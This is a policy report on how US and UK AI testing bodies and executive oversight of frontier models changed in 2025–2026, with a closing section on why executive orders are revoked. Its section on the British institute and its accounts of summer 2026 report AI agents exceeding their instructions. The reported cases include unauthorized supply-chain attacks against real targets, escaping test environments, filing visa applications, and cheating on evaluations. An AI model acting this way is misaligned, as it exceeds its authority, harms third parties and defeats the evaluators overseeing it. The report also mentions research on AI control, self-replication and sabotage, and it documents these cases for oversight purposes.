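Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in February 2025. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint fits the institute poorly, since it never had the power to regulate.

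Lutnick kept the center within NIST and kept its core work of testing AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Several tasks were new or far more prominent than before. The center would assess rival countries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and track international competition. It would also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a task more diplomatic and commercial than scientific.

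| | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason given | Focus on serious risks with security implications | Support for innovation; an end to "censorship and regulations" |
| Subjects dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | None by name, but "safety" appears only in the old title |
| Subjects added | Criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse images | Rival countries' AI, international competition, resistance to foreign regulation |
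| Loss of human control | Kept in view in Kyle's letter | Not mentioned |
| Place in government | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Evaluators can already show that a model helps with a cyberattack, but evidence that a future model might escape human control is mostly indirect. An official could therefore cite Lutnick's word "demonstrable" to exclude loss of control, while another could argue for including it because "such as" leaves the list open.

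### What the American center has done

The US institute signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It then worked with the British institute to test two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, in December, OpenAI's o1.

The companies' agreements with this government body outlasted the change of president, but on different terms. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI said it had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

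On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, government staff can evaluate models before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which let testers measure what a model can do when it does not refuse. CAISI then had agreements with five leading developers, up from two under Biden, so its access to models grew after the renaming.

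The center's leadership became much less stable. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), Fall, the director who announced the May agreements, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that in about April Lutnick had invited the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

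By then the center had its third name in three years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The administration had also transferred some testing roles to the National Security Agency. In November ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

One of its last public products was a July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, conducted jointly with the British institute. The two bodies found that the model trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The assessment matched Lutnick's instruction to evaluate foreign AI and showed that the April 2024 partnership had survived both renamings.

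### What the British institute has done

The British institute has published far more, so outsiders can compare its stated priorities with its work. Much of that work concerns cyberattacks. In April 2026 AISI reported on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and finished 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

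OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. In May, AISI reported that in one narrow set of its cyber tests, the length of tasks models could finish unaided had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up.

The institute also documented weaknesses in this kind of testing. Standard evaluations limit how much computing power a model may use, and the institute showed that raising the limit changes how capable the model appears. In July it reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

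Its research since the renaming also covers subjects that most specialists would consider part of safety. In 2025 it released a test of whether models can copy themselves to other machines, and a software library for experiments on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. In 2026 it tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and examined whether AI systems would become harder to oversee as they improved. With partners, it assembled £27 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and chose 60 projects to fund.

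An accident in 2026 showed how closely the two subjects are connected. During a routine test of hacking ability at the institute, AI agents went beyond their instructions and took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed the incident and then investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack, in which an intruder reaches victims by tampering with software they use. In September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

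The institute has also continued to study how AI affects its users, including its powers of persuasion, its answers to voters' questions and its tendency to flatter. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of the articles on its blog since the renaming is devoted to discrimination, but neither were any from the year before. This gives some support to Kyle's statement that the work would not change.

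### Narrower work or political cover?

Critics of both renamings argued that the new names narrowed what the institutes would examine. Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the American change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the UK institute's scope. AI Now, an American institute that studies the power of AI companies, objected to the UK institute's partnership with military scientists, arguing that frontier models carry significant risks when governments use them for national security.

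Others saw the new names as a way to continue the work under governments that had grown impatient with talk of safety. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties, industry and the public.

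There is strong evidence that the British institute's remit narrowed to exclude bias, but only weak evidence that it narrowed in any other way. The government itself announced that the institute would not work on bias, although the OECD's database describes a "broader mandate". The institute became more outspoken about extreme risks after the renaming. In November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted their warning that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although they called themselves highly uncertain. They also told him that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

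The evidence that the new name protected the British institute is weaker. The government that renamed it had no plan to close it. The institute survived a change of prime minister and the breakup of its parent department in July 2026, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced new funding for it that October. But public concern about AI had by then risen sharply, at a speed Burnham called "unbelievable", so ministers would probably have wanted such a body under any name.

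The argument that the new name protected the institute is stronger in the United States. The new administration dismissed Homeland Security's AI advisory board and revoked the order behind much of the government's AI safety work, but it kept the testing body and signed more agreements with developers. Lutnick could present the center as a service to industry, which would have been awkward under the old name. No one can know whether he would have closed it otherwise, and developers had their own reasons to want a single point of contact in Washington.

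The renaming did not secure the center's independence, however. As long as the center publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its staff still study loss of control over AI, so the charge that its work has narrowed is hard to prove or refute. The move toward White House control began about ten months after the June 2025 renaming, and the center still took part in a published assessment in July 2026. The new name therefore probably weakened the center less than that move and the later loss of public results did.

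### What protects each institute in law

No statute requires the American or British government to maintain its institute, or requires companies to give either institute access to their models.

The Commerce Department chose to create CAISI, and a commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close it without a vote in Congress. The House science committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress has not enacted such a law. The center's agreements with developers are voluntary.

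The British institute is part of a government department and has no separate legal existence. According to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, Kyle told technology executives that a forthcoming AI bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organization with some independence from ministers. The bill did not become law. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. The government gave much the same answer to a question in the House of Lords that October.

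A British prime minister can therefore move the institute as easily as an American commerce secretary can rename CAISI. Burnham moved it in July 2026. The UK government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* announced that he was breaking up the science and technology department and moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. The move put the institute closer to the center of power, but a later prime minister could reverse it in the same way.

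The British institute's lack of a right to see models has already had consequences. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it new models until US officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Ross Kelly, 2026), this was the second model Anthropic had kept from the institute within a month. Britain's choice of the word "security" for the institute's name had not given it special standing in Washington. An administration official explained the policy by saying that "they're American companies".

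The White House dropped the request in October, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days and concluded that the institute could no longer take early access for granted. They wrote that Britain had no legal means of obtaining the models during those 17 days, and that only legislation could give the institute a right to early access.

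## How model oversight was rebuilt by executive action in 2026

On 2 June 2026, a little over sixteen months after revoking Order 14110, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking AI developers to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. The announcement that prompted the order had come only about two months earlier. That June, his administration also used export law in a way that took two of Anthropic's models offline. By December it had added an accord with six companies, a task force and a list of deadlines. Congress did not vote on any of these steps.

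### From Mythos to a signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company shared it only with selected organizations, through an early-access program called Project Glasswing. According to Tom's Hardware, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Defenders can fix such flaws if they learn of them first, but an attacker with the same model could use them to break in.

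The administration changed direction within weeks. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order, and one early draft would have made government review mandatory. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the leading developers were cooperating, partly to avoid "more draconian steps". According to a later Miami Herald article, Politico reported in May that companies might need a government "green light" before releasing advanced models.

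The IAPP relayed an account in which Trump's advisers split into three camps over how strictly to oversee AI models. David Sacks, who had been the president's AI adviser, favored a light touch. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions, because foreign adversaries might turn models like Mythos into weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models.

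Trump called off a planned signing on 21 May. Senior aides later persuaded him that the administration could not put the matter off indefinitely, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He approved a revised text on the night of 1 June and signed it on 2 June, after aides finished the wording that morning. The main change cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called this the AI industry's latest victory over heavier oversight.

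### What section 3 provides

Most of Order 14409 concerns defending computer networks. It directs agencies to protect federal systems, sets up a clearinghouse at the Treasury to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and calls on prosecutors to prioritize crimes in which hackers use AI. Section 3, which covers the models themselves, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce a test and a framework (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

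The test is a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials use it to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The wording leaves unclear whether the NSA director chooses the threshold, rules on each model, or does both. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer cannot tell from public documents whether a new model is covered and has to ask the government.

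A developer that joins the voluntary framework can ask for that ruling while still building the model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the text, this period comes before the limited release to partners, so the public may wait considerably longer than 30 days. News reports often described it as 30 days before public release.

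Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but does not stop them from using powers they hold under other laws. Section 5 preserves the authority that statutes give to each agency, and the Commerce Department relied on such authority ten days later.

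The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several gaps in the scheme. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse.

### The two orders compared

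Trump's order returned to a subject he had dropped in January 2025, but by a different route.

| | Order 14110 (October 2023) | Order 14409, section 3 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Compulsory reports | Voluntary cooperation |
| Legal power over companies | Defense Production Act | None cited |
| Risks that bring a model within the order | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyber capabilities |
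| How officials identify covered models | Published thresholds of computing power, until Commerce set its own | Classified benchmark |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Director of the NSA |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures, test results | Access to the model itself |
| When | From the planning of a training run onward | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
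| Control over early access | None | Officials help choose the trusted partners |
| Approval before release | Not required | Not required; section 3(c) disclaims it |
| What outsiders can see | Thresholds and reporting topics public, company answers confidential | Order public, benchmark classified, framework unpublished when officials completed it |

Order 14409 is legally weaker than Order 14110 and covers fewer risks. It would not cover a model that made it much easier to build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy centered on cybersecurity and national security, even as the leading developers warned of wider dangers.

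However, Trump's framework goes further than Biden's reporting duty by letting officials run a model, not just read documents about it. The US AI Safety Institute had already obtained similar access from two developers by agreement, but the new order involves the NSA, which knows far more about offensive hacking than a standards body does. The new order also gives officials a say in who receives a model first, which Biden's order never did.

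### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, covering its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the directive required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

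The Congressional Research Service later described Lutnick's letter as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier AI model". The letter did not restrict American users, but in practice it removed a product that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The government did not publish its reasons. Mayer Brown cites press reports that another US company had told senior officials about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to the model's full hacking capabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.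 Anthropic is an interested party, and outsiders cannot check its account without the government's evidence.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment with customers in China. Those letters concern specific buyers, while the one to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

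Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lawyers doubted both because these rules govern exports, and an Anthropic customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model.

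Under US export law, a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California has made a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and that users of Fable never see its weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

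The government's best reply is that a rival can train its own model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. Enough answers can transfer some of the original's abilities, so giving access to a model might amount to slowly releasing the technology. This reply is unconvincing, according to the essay, because the same regulations exclude compiled software from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The military intelligence ground had some factual support, since foreign services would plainly value a model that finds unknown flaws, but it did not explain a restriction on Canadians or Britons.

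Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Three days later Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5, but not the one on Fable 5. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The withdrawal made an early court ruling less likely and left Commerce free to try the same argument again.

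### How voluntary the system is

Two weeks after Anthropic, OpenAI also faced government involvement in a release, though in a milder form. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said officials had asked for this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

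No law required OpenAI to wait, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the company had just seen what could happen to a developer that displeased the administration. A request carries more weight in those circumstances. The White House had also intervened by request in the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* observed that officials had no specific power to block the model and no stated threshold for doing so, and that Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

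The administration can fairly say that it ultimately refused neither company permission. It delayed or narrowed the releases for a few weeks while it dealt with a new kind of security risk, and the think tank concedes that the administration's action on Mythos may have been legitimate. But a system can work like licensing without many refusals if developers don't believe they can release a model over the government's objection, and after June 2026 no leading American developer had much reason to believe it could. Anthropic also complied with the White House's September request to keep new models from Britain's testers.

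The informal system lacks the protections that normally come with a license. License applicants can usually read the criteria, receive a written decision and appeal. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute and through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The framework that Order 14409 called for did not supply those protections. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finalized it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but gave no details of its contents. On 10 September it was still unpublished. The administration finished it in 62 days, whereas Commerce under Biden had failed to complete its reporting rule in almost fifteen months. A voluntary framework needs no public comment period or proof of statutory authority,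 so officials can write and change one quickly.

### A new name and an accord

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had gone outside their test environments, in some cases into other organizations' systems. On 29 September, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House, where he and six of them signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

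He also signed an executive order that day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, the order is number 14434 and leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged. Trump objected that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities.

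The order's most substantial provision gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. He also had to advise whether that definition should replace the federal legal definition of AI, which both Order 14110 and Trump's 2025 replacement used. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" two months later, in December.

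The accord is a separate document about safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. First, a company should have internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop the model from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor should check them independently. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

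Unlike Order 14409, the text also covers biological and chemical risks and the behavior of the models themselves. It creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves, although the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee this work (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

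An Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman quoted by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Before the Force's first official meeting, its leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of such incidents or inadequate corrections. At that meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks, with subjects including "model control and accountability". The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

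Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The administration has returned to the idea that developers must tell the government about dangerous events, which was part of the case for Biden's reporting duty. Commerce can still compel some of this information, but the Force has so far relied on warnings.

On 3 December the Force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

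| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over model safety; engage an outside auditor; announce a plan and schedule for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for those controls; aim to convene an independent committee of the board, which would review compliance |

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a firm that falsely announced an audit might run some legal risk, but lateness alone would be hard to punish that way. The more realistic threat is political, because the same administration decides which companies receive government contracts and has already sent one of the six companies an export directive.

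A company could also meet every deadline and achieve little. It must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor's findings have no deadline. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that the companies have promised to monitor "key areas" whose full definition is still unsettled. They have promised only to "aim" for the board meeting.

### The promises of 2023

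Biden had also begun with voluntary commitments. In July 2023, three months before Order 14110, seven companies made eight promises at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

| | Biden commitments, 2023 | Trump accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; later Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (in December, SpaceX) |
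| Main promises | Test models before release, share information on risks, protect model weights, invite reports of flaws, label AI-made content, publish models' limits, study social risks, apply AI to major social problems | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, oversight by an independent board committee |
| Outside checks | Outside experts test models, but nobody audits the promises | An external auditor assesses whether the controls work |
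| Dates | None | Five steps, due by the end of December 2026 or January 2027 |
| Legal penalty | None | None |
| Known compliance | Uneven | First deadlines at the end of December 2026 |

In a 2025 paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies using only what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so a low score there does not prove that they did nothing, but it does mean that after two years the public could not tell whether they had kept the promise.

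The accord improves on this design because it assigns the checking to a named outsider and sets dates for the first steps. But it covers fewer companies. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026. The accord also omits the earlier promises to label AI-made content and publish models' limitations.

Trump could not revoke the 2023 promises along with Order 14110 because they were the companies' own commitments. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulation on the same subjects came into force. After January 2025, however, the White House stopped asking whether the companies were keeping them. A later president who lost interest in the Force could neglect the accord in the same way.

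### Risk or discretion?

The events of 2026 give some support to the view that the loss of a particular executive order matters less than it seemed in January 2025. Trump had campaigned against Order 14110 and complained of burdens on developers, yet he began to rebuild oversight within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do. He had no ideological reason to do so, but his own officials, including Bessent and Hegseth, pressed for it, and the leading companies cooperated. On this view, if the danger is real, any president will eventually have to respond to it.

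The sequence of events supports part of this. A new capability clearly prompted the new policy, since no election or change in the law came between it and the old one. But oversight returned only for risks that had already become visible. Order 14409 followed a model that could hack, and it covers hacking. The accord's clause on models that enter systems in unintended ways followed incidents in which models had done so. The accord mentions biological weapons, but the order does not, and neither gives the government the advance notice of large training runs that Biden's proposed rule would have required. If the first clear demonstration of a danger is a disaster, a government that waits for it will respond too late.

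The form of oversight depended heavily on a few people. Within about two months, the administration considered mandatory review, then 90 days of voluntary access, then no order at all, and finally 30 days of voluntary access. Changes in the balance among the president's advisers could explain those shifts, while the facts about Mythos changed too little to do so. The NSA director applies a secret test, officials help choose who receives a model first, and the commerce secretary stopped a product available worldwide with a private letter.

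This much discretion can also serve purposes other than safety. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute, and some observers suspected that the June letter was further punishment. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken that theory because OpenAI had no such dispute, although it received a request rather than a directive like Anthropic's. Critics quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* feared that the White House would abuse any licensing power. The Center for American Progress gives the example of officials granting one political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. Nobody has shown that this happened, but outsiders would have had difficulty finding out because the framework was unpublished.

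The return of oversight is therefore good evidence that a visible threat can lead even a reluctant president to act. It is much weaker evidence that the next response will be timely, cover the right risks or treat companies alike, because Trump's officials decided these matters case by case and can decide differently next time.

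## Why presidents undo their predecessors' orders, and how often

Presidents leave most of the executive orders they inherit in place. Lowande and Poznansky (2024) report in *Executive action that lasts* that about three-quarters of the nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and early 2021 have never been formally revoked. Yet on 20 January 2025 Trump revoked 67 of Biden's 162 orders, or 41%, in a single order. A president who wants a safety measure to outlast their term needs to know which figure is the better guide to whether it will survive.

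### Promises that become inconvenient

A government can fail to keep a good policy even if its aims never change. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, called this problem inconsistency, now usually known as time inconsistency. One of their examples is a flood plain where, ideally, nobody would build. The government announces that it will not pay for dams there. People build houses anyway because they foresee that protecting the houses will then be worth the cost, so the government will build the dams after all. The government would have done better to ban building from the start.

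Kydland and Prescott also put the argument in mathematical form. In a version with two periods, S is social welfare, π₁ and π₂ are the government's policies, and x₁ and x₂ are the public's decisions. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how those decisions depend on policy. A government that waits until the second period and then picks the best policy solves:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

By then x₁ is in the past, so the government takes it as given. A government that could fix π₂ in advance would add another term to the left-hand side:

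(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The part before the brackets measures how much people's early decisions respond to the policy they expect later, and the part in brackets measures how much those decisions affect welfare. If either part is zero, waiting does no harm. Otherwise, the government loses something by keeping its options open.

Safety rules for AI can have the same structure. Suppose a president announces that, from next year, companies may release a model only if they have protected its weights against theft. If several companies have trained valuable models without that protection by then, the president will be tempted to grant waivers. A company that expects a waiver has little reason to pay for security now.

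In this example the president's goals stay the same. Elections make the problem worse, because the next president may never have wanted the rule. Kydland and Prescott noted that a change of administration immediately alters what people expect of future policy, and therefore how they act now.

### Institutions that make promises believable

One solution is to prevent any one person from making the later decision alone. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) studies England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which limited the monarch's power. A king who could change the rules alone was tempted to borrow money and then refuse to repay it. Lenders knew this, so even a king who meant to repay had trouble convincing them. After 1688 the king needed Parliament's cooperation, which made default harder and the promise to repay more believable. The paper's abstract cites capital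 markets as evidence that the new arrangements worked remarkably well.

An excerpt in PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments* argues that a rule the sovereign can easily revise has different effects from an identical rule the sovereign cannot revise. By this reasoning, the reporting duty Biden imposed on companies would have been more credible in a statute than in an executive order, even with the same wording, because companies would have known that a new president needed Congress to repeal it.

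In *Credible Commitment*, a reply to North and Weingast, David Stasavage argues that multiple veto points (people or bodies that can each block a change) usually make a promise more credible but are neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility. A promise that one person could break can still be credible if that person has good reason to keep it. Clinton's 1993 order on regulatory review survived under presidents of both parties, probably because every president wants control over agencies. A safety order that also gave the White House something useful, such as early knowledge of what new models can do, might last for the same reason.

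### Protecting a policy from the next administration

The political scientist Terry Moe observed that nobody in a democracy owns public authority. Groups in power can create an agency or program, but because their opponents may soon control it, they have a reason to protect it with detailed mandates, fixed procedures and limits on political appointees, even if these make it slower or less effective. Opponents bargain for features of their own, looking for structures that will "inhibit the agency's performance and open it up to external control", as Moe wrote in a passage quoted in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*, adambrown.info's notes on his essay. The president tries to keep the agency in line with White House priorities.

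By Moe's reasoning, a president can insulate an AI testing body from the next president only by giving up some control over it now. Presidents also have fewer ways than Congress to insulate such a body, and the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on the FTC weakened one of the strongest, protecting officials from dismissal.

Agencies can be undone as well as orders. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62% of the US agencies created since 1946 had been terminated by 1997. Political turnover was one of the main causes, and the risk rose when an agency's opponents gained power.

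Officials try to protect their policies before they leave office. In *Strategic Subdelegation*, Feinstein and Nou studied cases in which political appointees passed their authority down to career civil servants, whom a new administration cannot replace as easily. Appointees did this more when the civil servants shared their views, and especially in the last months before the other party took over.

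A president can also protect an order by creating supporters for it. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a formal model of presidential policymaking, shows how an order can strengthen the interest groups that benefit from it and so weaken later opposition. An order that required outside audits of frontier models, for example, would create paying work for auditors, who would lobby to keep it. Order 14110's reporting requirement created few such supporters, because the companies bore the cost while the benefit was spread across a public that would hardly notice if the reports stopped.

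### What predicts revocation

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) examines how long executive orders last, which researchers had written much less about than why presidents issue them. Thrower used records of orders issued from 1937 to 2013, about a quarter of which had been revoked. She applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate the "hazard" of revocation, meaning the chance that a president revokes an order at a given time if nobody has revoked it already.

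Thrower expected orders to last longer if the president had issued them under divided government, when the other party controls at least part of Congress, because such orders would tend to be more moderate. She also expected orders to last longer if they had a firm basis in statute, and to be revoked sooner if an ideological opponent was in the White House. Her results supported all three expectations. The effect sizes in the table come from student notes, Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, so they may be only approximate.

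Lowande and Poznansky corrected and extended Thrower's data, then examined a simpler question, whether a president revokes an order during the next full presidential term. The average chance was 11%.

| Feature of the order | Thrower: change in the hazard | Lowande and Poznansky: change in the chance of revocation next term |
|---|---|---|
| Next or current president is from the other party | Higher | About 4.5 percentage points higher |
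| Issued under divided government | 20% lower | About 3 points lower |
| Rests on recent statutory authority | 30% lower | Not in the main model |
| Concerns foreign policy | 24% lower | No clear effect |
| Has results that are hard to undo | Not tested | About 6.6 points lower |

The two columns use different units. A 20% lower hazard is a proportional reduction, so it would turn a yearly risk of 5% into 4%. A change of 4.5 percentage points is large against an average of 11%, but even with it, a president from the other party leaves most recent orders in place.

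Thrower's exact estimates are less reliable than they appear in the table. In the supplement to their article, Lowande and Poznansky report that her data named the wrong revoking president for 65 orders and missed 20 revocations. Correcting these errors left the results broadly similar. But adding or dropping control variables could make most of the main effects positive, negative or statistically insignificant. The effect of disagreement between the old president and the new one was the most robust to these changes.

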